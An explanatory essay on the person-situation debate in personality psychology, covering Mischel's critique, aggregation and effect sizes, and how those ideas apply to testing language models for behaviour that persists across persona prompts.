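# The person-situation debate in psychology and what it implies for testing language models across personas

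## Two versions of one question: whose behaviour is it?

The person-situation debate in personality psychology is about how much of people's behaviour comes from lasting traits and how much from the situation they are in. It took its modern form in 1968, when Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that people's behaviour varies too much between situations for broad traits to describe them well. Defenders of traits replied that steady differences between people appear when observers average behaviour over many occasions. According to Furr's encyclopedia entry *Person-Situation Debate*, most theories that came out of the debate are interactionist, meaning that they explain behaviour by personality and situation acting together.

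Researchers who test large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, face a similar question. One network can speak as almost any character a user describes, and its behaviour may stay the same or change from one character to the next. In either case, does the behaviour belong to the network or to the character?

Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, compares two children with the same overall level of aggression. One lashes out when other children approach him to play, but takes a scolding from an adult more meekly than most. The other shows the opposite pattern. A teacher who supervised only the playground would call the first child aggressive, while a teacher who met him only to tell him off would call him placid, and both would have good evidence.

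The machine example comes from *ANIMASK*, in which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models play characters from short stories and drama scripts. One character, Isolde Varne, places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 affirmed this belief in character when the researchers interviewed her inside the story. Yet at a decision where her description called for force, the model made a more cautious choice, as it also did when the researchers removed the description. Another character, Sela, is a shopkeeper's daughter who investigates persistently because her town has run short of water. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 held back at one point in the story without her description, but went straight to investigation and confrontation with it.

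Either case could be misreported. Someone who saw only Isolde's retreat might write that ruthless characters back down under pressure, attributing to the character a caution that the network also shows without her. Someone who saw only Sela might call Kimi K2.6 a confrontational network, although the boldness disappeared when her description was removed. The mistake matters more outside fiction. Zhang and colleagues point to simulated societies, companion chatbots, game characters and synthetic survey respondents, where an observer may mistake the character for a person. A social scientist who fills a simulated town with risk-takers and watches them hold back may have learned about one company's training rather than about risk-takers. A safety tester who sees no threats while the network plays one polite character may have learned only about that character, which the next user can replace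 by writing a sentence.

### Traits, correlations and two kinds of steadiness

A trait is a lasting tendency that makes one individual behave differently from others across a range of situations. It predicts a person's place relative to others, so a psychologist who attributes a woman's talkativeness to high extraversion expects her to talk more than other people do at work, at dinner and on the train, though not necessarily equally much in all three. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, notes that nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at the Department of Motor Vehicles, but that the most talkative guest at the party will probably also be the most talkative person in the queue.

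Psychologists measure how well individuals keep their places with a correlation coefficient, written *r*. It runs from −1 to +1. A value near +1 means that individuals who score high on one measure score high on the other as well; near 0, the first score tells an observer nothing about the second; near −1, the order reverses. For paired scores *x* and *y* with averages x̄ and ȳ, the formula is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \; \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

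The numerator multiplies each individual's deviations from the two averages and adds up the products. A product is positive if the individual is above both averages or below both, and negative if they are above one and below the other. The denominator rescales the sum to between −1 and +1.

Suppose an observer counts how many aggressive acts each of five children commits per week when they are with other children in June and July, and when they are with adults in June.

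| Child | With peers, June | With peers, July | With adults, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| E | 10 | 8 | 1 |

In the two June columns, the averages are 6 acts with peers and 3 with adults. The products of the distances from these averages add up to −2, and the squared distances add up to 40 and 10, so *r* = −2/√400 = −0.10. Knowing which children fight with their peers barely helps to guess which ones defy adults. This correlation measures **cross-situational consistency**, which is how far individuals keep their rank order on a behaviour from one kind of situation to another.

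The result is very different for the June and July columns for peers. Both average 6, the products add up to 32, and each set of squared distances adds up to 40, so *r* = 32/40 = 0.80. This correlation measures **temporal stability**, the extent to which an individual's behaviour in one kind of situation repeats when that kind of situation recurs.

Child E is the boy from the playground. He ranks first with peers in June and second in July, but last with adults. High temporal stability can therefore occur without any cross-situational consistency, and anyone who meets E in only one setting will find him predictable. If he also scored low with adults month after month, his pattern of highs and lows would be what interactionists call an if-then signature.

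Two properties of this kind of correlation matter later for networks. First, it does not reflect a shift that everyone shares. If every child committed exactly half as many acts with adults as with peers, *r* would be 1, even though every child behaved differently in the two settings. Second, it can only be calculated across several individuals who differ, because observing one child in a hundred situations gives an average and a spread but no rank order.

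### How one network plays many characters

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards, whatever a user types. The network takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This loop produces everything a chatbot writes, so there are two ways to change its behaviour: change the weights or change the input text.

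A persona prompt does the second. It tells the network which character to speak or act as, and usually sits in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. It can be very short. One template in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) tells the network to "Adopt the persona of someone deeply" risk-seeking and bold, or cautious and risk-averse, and adds a sentence on how such a person treats uncertainty. *The Persona Paradox* (2026) keeps the character an emergency physician and varies only whether the physician is cautious or bold. Other prompts show the character instead of describing it. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) insert a display name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts from an account on a social network for AI agents.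 Sela's card in *ANIMASK* is several pages long and covers her way of speaking, her values, what only she knows, what her body can do, and how she tends to react to particular events.

A persona prompt that mentions the test task might simply dictate the answer. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), each persona gives an attitude towards risk and says how the agent intends to act when a choice is risky, but none mentions the foraging task that the agents then face, its predators or its rewards.

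*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes that the word "persona" is vague and uses it to mean the hidden characteristics, such as values and style, that persist across documents by one speaker. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) separates the pattern of behaviour a model expresses from the system prompt used to elicit it. Here, "persona prompt" means the text, and "character" means the figure that the network portrays in a given conversation. The distinction is worth keeping because the portrayal can fall short of the text.

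A network that receives no persona prompt still behaves like a particular character. Developers first train it to predict text by a vast number of authors, which lets it continue the words of many kinds of speaker. They then post-train it, which may include using examples of good conversations and rewards based on human ratings. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as teaching the network to play one character, a helpful, honest and harmless AI Assistant. The assistant default is how a network trained in this way behaves when nobody asks for another character. Lu and colleagues sampled it using four prompts along the lines of "Respond as yourself", and also with no system prompt.

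*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that the default is closer to another persona than to the network's own behaviour. On its account, a network learns to simulate diverse characters, post-training selects and refines one of them, and a user who talks to an assistant is talking to something roughly like a character in a story. Zhang and colleagues make the narrower point that removing a persona with their method reveals the result of post-training, not the tendencies the network had before it. The default is therefore a useful baseline, but it doesn't show how the underlying network behaves on its own.

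Zhang and colleagues also offer a compact way to write down how the two influences meet in one decision:

$$P(a) = \frac{q(a) \times w(a)}{\sum_{b} q(b) \times w(b)}$$

The left side is the probability that the network produces action *a*, given its persona and the story so far. On the right, *q* measures how strongly the persona calls for that action, and *w* measures how readily the network produces it whatever the persona. The denominator adds up the same product over every action *b* open to the character, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The formula organises measurements and does not describe the mechanisms inside the network.

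Suppose a character can wait or threaten, and the network alone would give waiting a probability of 0.9 and threatening 0.1. A reckless persona favours the threat by 0.8 to 0.2. Multiplying the two sets of weights gives 0.18 for waiting and 0.08 for threatening, so the reckless character still waits 69% of the time. If the persona instead favours the threat by 0.95 to 0.05, the products are 0.045 and 0.095, and the character threatens 68% of the time. The same network can therefore look like Isolde's case or like Sela's, depending on how strongly the prompt favours the threat.

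The arithmetic also shows why a character's behaviour alone can't separate the network's influence from the persona's. A character who waits 69% of the time could come from this cautious network under a reckless persona, or from a bolder network under a persona that is neutral about waiting. Telling these apart requires changing either the network or the persona while keeping the other fixed.

### What a persona-invariance test infers

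In a persona-invariance test, the tester gives one network the same task under different persona prompts, such as a pirate, a librarian and a ruthless heiress, and scores the same behaviour each time. The tester then attributes whatever persists across the personas to the network. Each prompt needs to be run several times because software usually picks tokens partly at random, so two runs with the librarian prompt will also differ.

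Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, built a setting that suits such a test. Their seventeen characters share the same underlying model, tools, memory configuration and chat interface, and differ only in their descriptions. Brennan and Cheong infer that any measurable difference between two characters comes from the descriptions, which is fairly safe with enough repeated runs. The persona-invariance test instead relies on characters behaving the same way, which has more possible causes than a difference between them does.

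A model may behave the same way across personas because of the task. Any character who can multiply will give 56 for seven times eight, so the agreement is not evidence of a disposition. The personas may also call for the same action. A careful librarian and a careful accountant should both read a contract before signing it. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues record, for every decision, which actions the persona supports, which action the character took, and which action the network takes with the persona removed. If the network takes the same action with and without the persona, and the persona supports that action, the network has followed the persona but would have made the same choice without it.

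A prompt may also fail to produce the persona, in which case the tester has compared the default assistant with itself. Interviews like Isolde's are one way to check. Another is to have a second language model sort the answers into full, partial or no role-play, as Lu and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a subtler problem with removing a persona halfway through a story. Earlier events happened with the persona in place, so the text the network still receives reflects its influence, and a persona that affected the behaviour can appear to have had no effect.

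The result of a persona test depends on what the tester counts as the same behaviour. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), which varies the persona on multiple-choice tests, measures both the change in accuracy and the change in which questions the model gets right. If the pirate answers questions 1 to 70 of a hundred correctly and the librarian answers 31 to 100 correctly, both have an accuracy of 70%, which looks like perfect invariance, but they share only 40 correct answers. Brennan and Cheong instead distinguish style from stance, since a persona can change how an agent sounds without changing what it recommends or refuses. They also warn against requiring uniformity across tasks, because a warm character ought to answer a grieving user and a holiday planner differently.

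Roytburg and Ippolito observe that studies of interacting agents often run every agent on a single base model. All the agents share whatever that model contributes, so comparing the characters can't reveal it. Roytburg and Ippolito therefore rotate the personas across several models. Even a careful test on one network can show that caution persists through every change of character, but not whether caution sets that network apart from others. A trait is a difference between individuals, so identifying one requires testing other networks with the same characters.

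## Mischel's case against broad traits

How people rank against one another on a behavior often changes with the situation. A boy who talks more than his cabin-mates at dinner may be one of the quieter ones on a hike. By 1968 psychologists had been reporting such results for about forty years, and Mischel built his argument on them.

### What trait theory predicted

On the classic view, as Mischel reconstructs it, a trait shows directly in behaviour. The more conscientious people are, the more conscientiously they will act, compared with others, in many different kinds of situation. A situation can make everybody act more or less conscientiously without contradicting the theory, but large and lasting changes in people's rank order count against it.

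To test the classic view of traits, an investigator picks a trait, lists situations in which it should show, records what each person does in each one, and correlates people's behavior across the situations. If the trait is broad, the correlations should all be high. The classic view also predicts that, after adjusting for each person's general level and the typical level in each situation, the remaining variation is noise and so should not recur in the same pattern a month later.

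### Honesty, talkativeness and conscientiousness

Mischel traces this line of research to *Studies in Deceit* (Hartshorne, May and colleagues, 1928), which examined dishonesty in schoolchildren for the Character Education Inquiry. Honesty is a demanding test case because many people regard it as the core of someone's character. If it is a broad trait, a child who copies answers more readily than her classmates should also be more willing to lie to a parent or keep someone else's coin. Mischel describes these studies as the first in a long series in which people's rank varied considerably from one situation to the next and correlations between situations were typically low.

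Theodore Newcomb (1929) looked for extraversion and introversion in 51 boys at a summer camp. He collected daily records of distinctly remembered incidents in 21 situations, including how much a boy talked at meals and what percentage of his time he worked or played alone. The average correlation across situations was about .14. According to Mischel, the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to become a social psychologist.

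A correlation of .14 barely helps an observer predict a boy's behavior from one situation to another. If a boy ranks about 9th of the 51 for talking at table, and the scores follow a bell curve, the best guess for his rank in another situation is about 23rd. Without knowing how he behaves at table, the best guess would be 26th, the middle of the group. Mischel adds that the correlations formed a bell curve with its peak at zero. A symmetrical curve peaks at its average, so the peak of zero and the average of .14 can't both be exact, but either figure is too low to support broad traits.

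Many investigators repeated the exercise over the next fifty years and, on Mischel's account, also found low correlations. These could mean that people's rankings relative to one another really changed between situations, or that the records were too noisy to correlate with anything. Most personality psychologists who responded to the 1968 book preferred the second explanation, and trait defenders such as Seymour Epstein later averaged behaviour over many situations to remove the noise.

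Mischel and Peake (1982) collected evidence on this choice fourteen years after the book appeared. They first asked undergraduates at a college in the American Midwest which behaviours and settings were relevant to conscientiousness and friendliness. This made it harder to blame a low correlation on researchers picking behaviours that meant nothing to the students. Mischel and Peake then observed conscientiousness repeatedly over a semester, in settings such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library.

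As in Newcomb's camp, behaviour varied greatly from one kind of situation to another. A student could be more conscientious than most in some settings and distinctly less so in others. Within a group of very similar situations, however, students' behaviour was stable over time. Noise alone can't explain this pattern, because purely random behaviour would also have been inconsistent when measured again a few weeks later.

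Suppose that tidying a room and returning library books on time each correlate .60 with themselves over a month. If a single tendency drove both behaviours and only random error weakened the correlations, tidying should also correlate .60 with returning books. Suppose the observed correlation is .15. Dividing it by .60 gives .25, an estimate of the correlation without the error. Random error therefore weakens the observed correlation, but most students would still rank differently on the two behaviours without it.

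This step relies on a judgement about which situations count as the same. Two Monday mornings in one classroom obviously do, while a lecture and a seminar may or may not. If investigators draw the groups too broadly, they mix different situations, which makes behaviour within a group look unstable. People look more consistent than they are if the groups are too narrow, because near-repeats are then counted as new situations. Asking the students which settings mattered reduces the risk of both errors but does not remove it.

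### The personality coefficient

The best-known number in Mischel's 1968 book is the "personality coefficient", a correlation of between .20 and .30. He found it repeatedly when researchers related "virtually any personality dimension inferred from a questionnaire" to almost any outside criterion, rather than one behaviour to another. The criterion had to involve responses sampled in a different medium, so a second questionnaire did not count. *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009) reprints the passage in which Mischel coined the phrase.

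Suppose a psychologist gives a hundred people a sociability questionnaire, and an observer times how long each person talks at lunch. The correlation between the questionnaire scores and the talking times is a personality coefficient. If the psychologist instead correlates the sociability scores with scores on a shyness questionnaire, people are describing themselves twice, and the correlation may be much stronger, as Mischel acknowledged correlations among questionnaires often are. A correlation between how long people talk at lunch and how long they talk in meetings measures cross-situational consistency.

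| What the researcher correlates | Name | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One questionnaire with another | No special name | Often much higher than .30 |
| A questionnaire with a criterion in a different medium | Personality coefficient | .20 to .30 |
| Behaviour in one situation with behaviour in another | Cross-situational consistency | About .14 on average in Newcomb's camp |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Even Funder, later in the same article, describes the coefficient as a limit on correlations among non-questionnaire measures, although one side of the comparison in the passage he reprints is a questionnaire.

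Even if trait theory is right, the correlation between two behaviours can differ from the correlation between a questionnaire and a behaviour. If two behaviours have only a single trait in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with that trait. If each behaviour correlates .37 with the trait, they correlate .37 × .37 = .14 with each other, which is Newcomb's figure. A good questionnaire that correlates .80 with the same trait will correlate .80 × .37 = .30 with either behaviour, which is the top of Mischel's range. Both figures can therefore be correct for the same group of people.

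A coefficient of .30 measures only how well the questionnaire predicts who talks more. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the questionnaire (higher than about 84% of people, on a bell curve) should on average talk 0.30 standard deviations more than the typical guest. The coefficient does not measure how strongly situations affect people. The observer may have timed all hundred people at the same lunch, in which case the situation did not vary.

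Correlations this low are of limited use to an employer or a clinician who wants to know what one person will do on one occasion, and this was Mischel's practical complaint about testing. Richard Nisbett raised the estimated ceiling to .40 in 1980, and defenders of traits have since argued that correlations of this size are more useful than they look. Funder concedes that personality research before 1968 relied overwhelmingly on questionnaires, and that Mischel was right to observe how little data existed for testing a claim about anything else. The shortage left the trait theorists without proof, but it also meant that Mischel's own generalisation rested on a fairly small number of behavioural studies.

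### Why observers still see traits

Almost everyone describes friends and colleagues as generous, shy or hot-tempered, and expects them to stay that way. Mischel calls the conflict between this intuition and the data the personality paradox. His solution is that people correctly notice that someone behaves consistently in similar situations, but mistake this for consistency across different situations. For example, a colleague who meets someone only at work mostly sees them in similar situations.

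The college study supported this view. Students' belief in their own consistency was strongly related to how stable their behaviour was within one kind of situation, but unrelated to how much it varied between kinds. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later reanalysed the data and found that students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the others. But their patterns of highs and lows in conscientiousness recurred, with an average correlation near .5, while the patterns of students who considered themselves inconsistent hardly recurred.

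These students, however, were judging themselves and had seen their own behaviour in every setting, which an outside observer usually has not. Mischel cites other studies in which people who could watch someone else in several situations formed impressions from such patterns, and notes that most experiments on impression formation do not give people that chance. His explanation is therefore better supported for self-perception than for snap judgements about strangers.

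*Personality traits and the eye of the beholder* describes a harsher view held by other psychologists, that traits, as lay people and psychologists conceive of them, are largely erroneous constructions of the perceiver. The article then questions the assumption, behind the evidence for this view, that any given trait applies to everybody. Perhaps only some people are consistent in, say, friendliness. A study that averages over the whole group would then report a low correlation, even though an observer who calls one of the consistent people friendly would be right.

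Funder quotes a 2006 introductory textbook, which teaches that people overemphasise personality and underestimate situations so pervasively that social psychologists call the tendency the fundamental attribution error. He doubts that the bias runs so uniformly in one direction. He argues that people who always underestimated situations would be constantly surprised at how easily they could change one another. Parents would marvel at how much a small change in the household affected their children's behaviour, and experimenters would be delighted at how reliably their manipulations worked. In his experience, people are usually surprised by how little massive efforts to change behaviour, including government programmes, achieve.

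Funder offers this as an everyday observation, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. A father whose new homework rule fails may have overrated the rule while still underrating the influence of his son's friends, and only the first mistake surprises him. Funder's other objection doesn't depend on surprise. He argues that saying observers give too much weight to the person and too little to the situation assumes that one can gain only if the other loses. Mischel also rejects this assumption and blames it for turning the discussion into a contest between person and situation. By 2004 he was writing that the intuition of consistency is neither paradoxical nor illusory, which largely contradicts the claim that traits exist only in the observer's mind.

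### What Mischel did not claim

By Mischel's account, most personality psychologists read his 1968 book as an attempt to destroy their field. He recalls a student telling him that a state licensing exam had asked which psychologist does not believe in personality, with "Mischel" as the correct answer.

Mischel's book had called global traits "excessively crude, gross units" for capturing the fine distinctions that people make between situations, and in 2004 he wrote that he would not change its conclusions. He thought the examiners had a point only if "personality" means a description of people in broad adjectives that leave out the situation.

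Mischel did agree that when researchers average behaviour over many situations, some people are more sociable or more punctual than others, and that this information is useful for many purposes. He also did not claim that situations matter more than persons, and he described the battles over which explains more of the variance as heated but futile. Mischel (1968) outlined a need to bring the situation into the study of personality, with a focus on the meaning that people have learned to attach to it. Mischel (2009) thanked the contributors to an anniversary issue for helping to build "an increasingly deep, cumulative, integrative science of personality".

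In 1973 Mischel also argued that there is no theoretical reason to expect people to behave alike in two situations unless the situations mean the same thing to them. He did not treat variation as a failure of character. A man who jokes with his friends but keeps quiet at a funeral is responding to a difference that matters. Mischel called this skill discriminative facility, and argued that people who lack it, and so respond in the same broad way everywhere, will adapt less well.

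It is less clear what should replace the broad trait. Funder gives the example of Mary, who is dominant at work but not at home. At home, she might defer to her husband about dinner but not about money. Each refinement makes the description more accurate but explains less, and there is no clear point at which to stop. If an observer sees that someone has many friends, infers extraversion, and predicts that he will like his music loud, the prediction may be wrong, so it tests the idea. But an observer who sees someone dominate business meetings and concludes that she tends to dominate business meetings has nothing left to test. Mischel tried to avoid this problem by grouping situations by what they mean to the person, so that the same reaction might be expected at school, at camp and at the family table whenever the same provocation occurs.

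## The defence of traits: averaging and effect size

Trait psychologists answered Mischel in two ways. Seymour Epstein and others argued that a single act is an unreliable sign of personality, but that stable differences between people appear once researchers average many acts. David Funder and others accepted correlations of .30 to .40 but denied that they were small.

### How averaging raises a correlation

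Psychologists call this averaging "aggregation". Rushton and his co-authors (1983) explain that the sum of many measurements is a more stable and representative estimate than any one of them, because the errors partly cancel. They reviewed twelve areas of developmental psychology known for negligible correlations, including the consistency of moral character across situations, and suggested that the correlations were often so low because researchers had failed to aggregate. School examinations rely on the same principle, since a good pupil may get one algebra question wrong but will rarely get most of forty wrong.

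Diener and Larsen (1984) report in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses* that Epstein showed in 1979, for several kinds of response, that averages over more occasions are more reliable. Epstein also considered single items of behaviour not only unreliable but too narrow to measure a broad trait.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain:

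$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Here *r* is the average correlation between two single measurements, *k* is the number of measurements in each average, and *r*ₖ is the expected correlation between two such averages. The formula assumes that the measurements are interchangeable, each an equally good sign of the trait.

Newcomb's camp records had an average correlation of .14 across 21 situations, which gives

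$$\frac{21 \times .14}{1 + 20 \times .14} = \frac{2.94}{3.80} = .77$$

Newcomb never observed a second set of 21 situations, so .77 is a prediction of what he would have found. Averaging makes prediction much more accurate. If a boy ranks 9th of the 51 on the first average, the best guess for his rank on the second is about 12th. If he ranks 9th in a single situation, the best guess for his rank in another is about 23rd.

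Averaging helps because a boy's unusually talkative moments offset his unusually quiet ones. Suppose that the differences between boys in any one situation have a variance of 100 units, of which 14 come from a tendency that shows in every situation and 86 from everything else. Averaging over 21 situations leaves the 14 units unchanged but divides the 86 by 21, to about 4. The shared tendency then accounts for 14 of about 18 units, or 77%.

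### Mischel and Peake's rejoinder

The dispute is about what the 86 units contain. Some may be error, such as a counsellor's faulty memory or a boy's headache. Others may be lasting differences specific to one situation, as when a boy talks at every meal and falls silent on every hike. Mischel and Peake accepted averaging over repeated occasions of the same situation, because it makes measurement more reliable. They objected to averaging over different situations, because it also removes the boy's steady contrast between meals and hikes, which is the inconsistency that critics and defenders of traits were arguing about.

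If 46 of the 86 units are lasting and specific to a situation, and the other 40 are momentary, averaging 21 meals shrinks the 40 to about 2 but leaves the 46 unchanged. The correlation between the average meal and the average hike is then 14/(14 + 46 + 2), or about .23.

| What the researcher correlates | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One meal with one hike | .14 |
| The average of 21 meals with the average of 21 hikes | .23 |
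| The average of 21 different situations with the average of 21 others | .77 |
| The average of 21 different situations with one new situation | .33 |

The last row, the square root of .77 × .14, relies on the same assumptions as the Spearman-Brown formula. A camp director who wants to know which boys will talk most over a whole summer should therefore use the average. The average is much less helpful for predicting who will speak up on tomorrow's hike, and watching the boys in a thousand other situations would raise the correlation only to .37.

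Both sides have their arithmetic right but disagree about what a trait should predict. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter argues that people who call someone friendly or conscientious usually mean how that person acts over the long term. Someone choosing a roommate, for example, cares less about one particular evening. This fairly describes much everyday talk about character. But the classic trait theory that Mischel attacked also predicted that behaviour in one situation would correlate highly with behaviour in another, and averaging over situations can't support that prediction.

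Averaging can produce a high correlation even when behaviour in single situations is only weakly related. If *r* is .05, averages of 100 situations should correlate .84, although if *r* is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of situations. Diener and Larsen warn that a correlation may be large simply because the researcher averaged more occasions, which makes studies hard to compare. They consider this especially serious for ratings by people who know someone well, since each rater draws on a different and usually unknown number of observations. In one study they cite, ratings of delinquents in different settings correlated .42 for apathetic behaviour and .52 for angry or defiant behaviour. Dudycha, who measured punctuality in 1936 from single responses, found only a little consistency. The raters had probably averaged many incidents in their heads, so the difference between the two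 studies doesn't necessarily mean that defiance is a broader trait than punctuality.

Averaging also discards information, and Epstein himself cautioned that inappropriate aggregation can lower both reliability and validity. Among the five children whose aggressive acts the observer counted in June, child C committed 6 a week with peers and 5 with adults, while child E committed 10 with peers and 1 with adults. Both average 5.5, but a teacher would need to handle them differently.

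### Forty-two students with alarm watches

Diener and Larsen collected data that separate the two kinds of averaging. Forty-two students at the University of Illinois wore watches that sounded at two random times a day for six weeks. At each alarm, they rated how they felt at that moment and noted whether they were alone or in conversation, working or relaxing, and in a typical or a novel situation. They made 3,512 reports, about 84 per student.

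Diener and Larsen averaged each student's reports within one kind of situation and correlated these averages with the same students' averages in the contrasting kind. Mischel and Peake accepted this averaging over occasions. Diener and Larsen then applied a Spearman-Brown-type formula in reverse to estimate the correlation between two single moments. The figures below compare time in conversation (about 25 reports per student) with time alone (about 19), and include a correction for unreliable measurement.

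| Self-rating | Averages, in company and alone | Single moments, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Positive mood | .72 | .10 |
| Negative mood | .81 | .16 |
| Feeling sociable | .13 | .01 |
| Physically active | .15 | .01 |
| Satisfied with life | .94 | .44 |

Diener and Larsen found that students who were happier than others in company were usually also happier than others when alone, provided that enough moments were averaged. Comparing any two single moments showed almost no such consistency. Much of the apparent inconsistency in mood between single reports therefore came from passing fluctuations, as Epstein would have expected. But, as Mischel would have expected, students who felt more sociable than the rest in conversation were hardly more likely to feel so when alone, even with 19 or more reports from each situation.

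Consistency also depended on which situations Diener and Larsen compared. Students' average physical activity correlated only .15 between time with others and time alone, but .76 between novel and typical situations. Some students also changed less than others across all three contrasts.

All the ratings are self-reports, including those for physical activity, and nobody observed the students' behaviour. A student who habitually circles high numbers will therefore look consistent whatever she feels. When Diener and Larsen statistically removed differences in how students used the scale and in how far they tried to look good, the correlation between average positive mood in the first and second three weeks fell only from .79 to .76. Their correction for unreliability is more debatable, as they acknowledge, because the dispute is partly about how reliably people respond. Without it, the .72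 for positive mood would be .58.

The single-moment figures are also calculated, and they depend on *k*. For positive mood over time, Diener and Larsen report a correlation of .48 between single moments, which matches the formula with *k* = 21. Three weeks at two reports a day is about 42 reports, and *k* = 42 gives roughly .31.

Later diary research also found that people's averages are stable even though their behaviour varies from day to day. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, people's average neurotic, extraverted and open experiences in one week correlated .93 to .96 with those in the next. But differences between people accounted for only 31% to 55% of the variation in daily behaviours, depending on the trait. The rest was day-to-day variation within each person, plus any error. *How Stable, Really?* describes studies by Fleeson and Gallagher in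 which behaviour also varied more within each person than between people. Questionnaire scores in those studies still predicted behaviour at random single moments well, which suggests that Diener and Larsen's very low estimates don't hold for every measure.

### Is a correlation of .40 small?

Averaging does not settle how to interpret the size of Mischel's personality coefficient, .20 to .30, or Nisbett's later ceiling of .40. Critics often square the correlation, so that .40 becomes .16, and say that personality explains 16% of the variance in behaviour and leaves 84% unexplained. Funder (2001), in *Personality*, cites Daniel Ozer's argument that squaring is a misleading way to judge a correlation's size, and prefers a display that Rosenthal and Rubin introduced in 1982.

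Suppose that 200 people take a sociability test. Half score high and half low, and at a party half of the 200 start a conversation with a stranger. A correlation of .40 then corresponds to this table:

| | Started a conversation | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 70 | 30 |
| Low scorers | 30 | 70 |

A psychologist who predicts that the high scorers will start conversations and the low scorers won't is right about 140 of the 200 people, or 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The percentage is 50 plus half the correlation times 100, so a correlation of .40 gives 70% and .30 gives 65%. A chapter published by W. W. Norton points out that an employer choosing people for an expensive training programme could save money with that advantage. It also reports that some kinds of test predict job performance with an average correlation of .41.

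The display slightly overstates the test's accuracy. It assumes that the correlation is between two yes-or-no measures that each divide people in half. If test scores and talking times both follow bell curves, and the psychologist splits each at the middle, a correlation of .40 gives about 63% correct predictions and .30 gives about 60%. These are still better than guessing, but lower than the display's 70% and 65%.

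A correlation can also be modest because behaviour has many causes. If six independent causes contributed equally to how much someone talks, each could correlate at most .41 with it, the square root of one sixth. Funder cites work by Ahadi and Diener to argue that correlations near .40 may be about the highest obtainable when a behaviour has several causes. Under those conditions, a trait that correlates .30 with a behaviour reaches about three-quarters of the maximum for any single cause.

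In 1983 Funder and Ozer put situations on the same scale. They took well-known social psychology experiments, which their colleagues regarded as demonstrations of the power of the situation, and converted the results into correlations. W. W. Norton lists five of the effects:

| What the experimenters varied | What they measured | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Attitude change | −.36 |
| How hurried people were | Helping | −.39 |
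| Number of bystanders | Helping | −.38 |
| Isolation of the victim | Obedience | .42 |
| Closeness of the authority figure | Obedience | .36 |

In Darley and Batson's 1973 hurry experiment, students at a seminary in Princeton came across someone who seemed to need help. W. W. Norton's *The Power of the Situation* recounts that they usually helped if they had time and rarely did if they were in a rush. Readers tend to find this result dramatic, but it corresponds to a negative correlation between hurry and helping that is about as strong as the correlations critics dismissed when they came from personality tests.

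Funder and Ozer's examples were classic experiments, so they may well overstate the usual effect of situations. In a wide-ranging 2003 review, Richard and colleagues found that the typical effect in a social psychology experiment was *r* = .21, with about two thirds falling between .06 and .36. That is close to the range Mischel gave for personality questionnaires. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) warned that a correlation of .40 or more is likely to be a gross overestimate that large samples and replications will rarely reproduce. Their warning applies equally to the famous experiments and to personality research.

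The comparison works well against anyone who says that situations matter far more than personality. It has less force against Mischel, who did not claim that situations matter more. It also can't settle how much situations matter in general, because the size of a situational effect depends on what the experimenter does. If Darley and Batson had set off a fire alarm, almost everyone would have left the building, and the correlation between the alarm and leaving would have been close to 1.

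### From single acts to whole lives

By 2009 Funder thought the best evidence for traits lay outside the laboratory. He wrote that personality measures predict important long-term life outcomes as well as specific behaviours, and cited Roberts and colleagues (2007) among others. In his 2001 review he had already listed research that used traits to understand violence, alcohol abuse, dangerous driving, job performance and marriage.

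Outcomes like these fit the aggregation argument. A driving record or a marriage reflects thousands of acts, so a tendency that barely shows on one afternoon can add up over years. These outcomes also answer Mischel's practical complaint about testing, at least for an insurer or employer who deals with large numbers of people and can tolerate being wrong about many of them.

The fact that traits predict life outcomes is weaker evidence that they are broad. A hostility questionnaire could predict divorce because people who score high pick fights with their spouses, even if they are pleasant at work. To show that the same tendency appears in both settings, a researcher still has to observe the same people at home and at work.

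### Why Funder declared the debate over

Funder said in 2001 that the debate was "about 98% over". One of his two grounds was that people's behaviour in one situation routinely correlates .40 or more with their behaviour in another. He added that even critics such as Nisbett granted the figure, but Nisbett had offered .40 as a ceiling for the correlations, not as a level they routinely reach. Newcomb's .14 is well below .40, and so are Diener and Larsen's estimates for single moments, except those for life satisfaction, which run from .44 to .70. Part of the disagreement may come from which behaviours researchers measure. W. W. Norton notes that expressive habits, such as how loudly someone talks or how much they gesture, are likely to be more consistent than attempts to reach a goal, such as impressing somebody.

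Funder also argued that average behaviour can change without rank order changing. Experimenters had found that children could wait twice as long for a treat after a small change to the situation, and some writers took this as evidence against stable personality. But all the children can wait longer and still keep their rank order, so Funder is right that such experiments are not evidence against traits. His argument doesn't apply to Newcomb's or Mischel and Peake's findings, though, because those concerned changes in rank order.

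*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* argues instead that the situationists were right about momentary behaviour, which varies greatly within a typical person and which traits don't predict very strongly. It also argues that trait psychologists were right about how a person typically acts over long periods. This view fits the alarm-watch data better for mood and life satisfaction than for sociability, where even the averages barely agreed.

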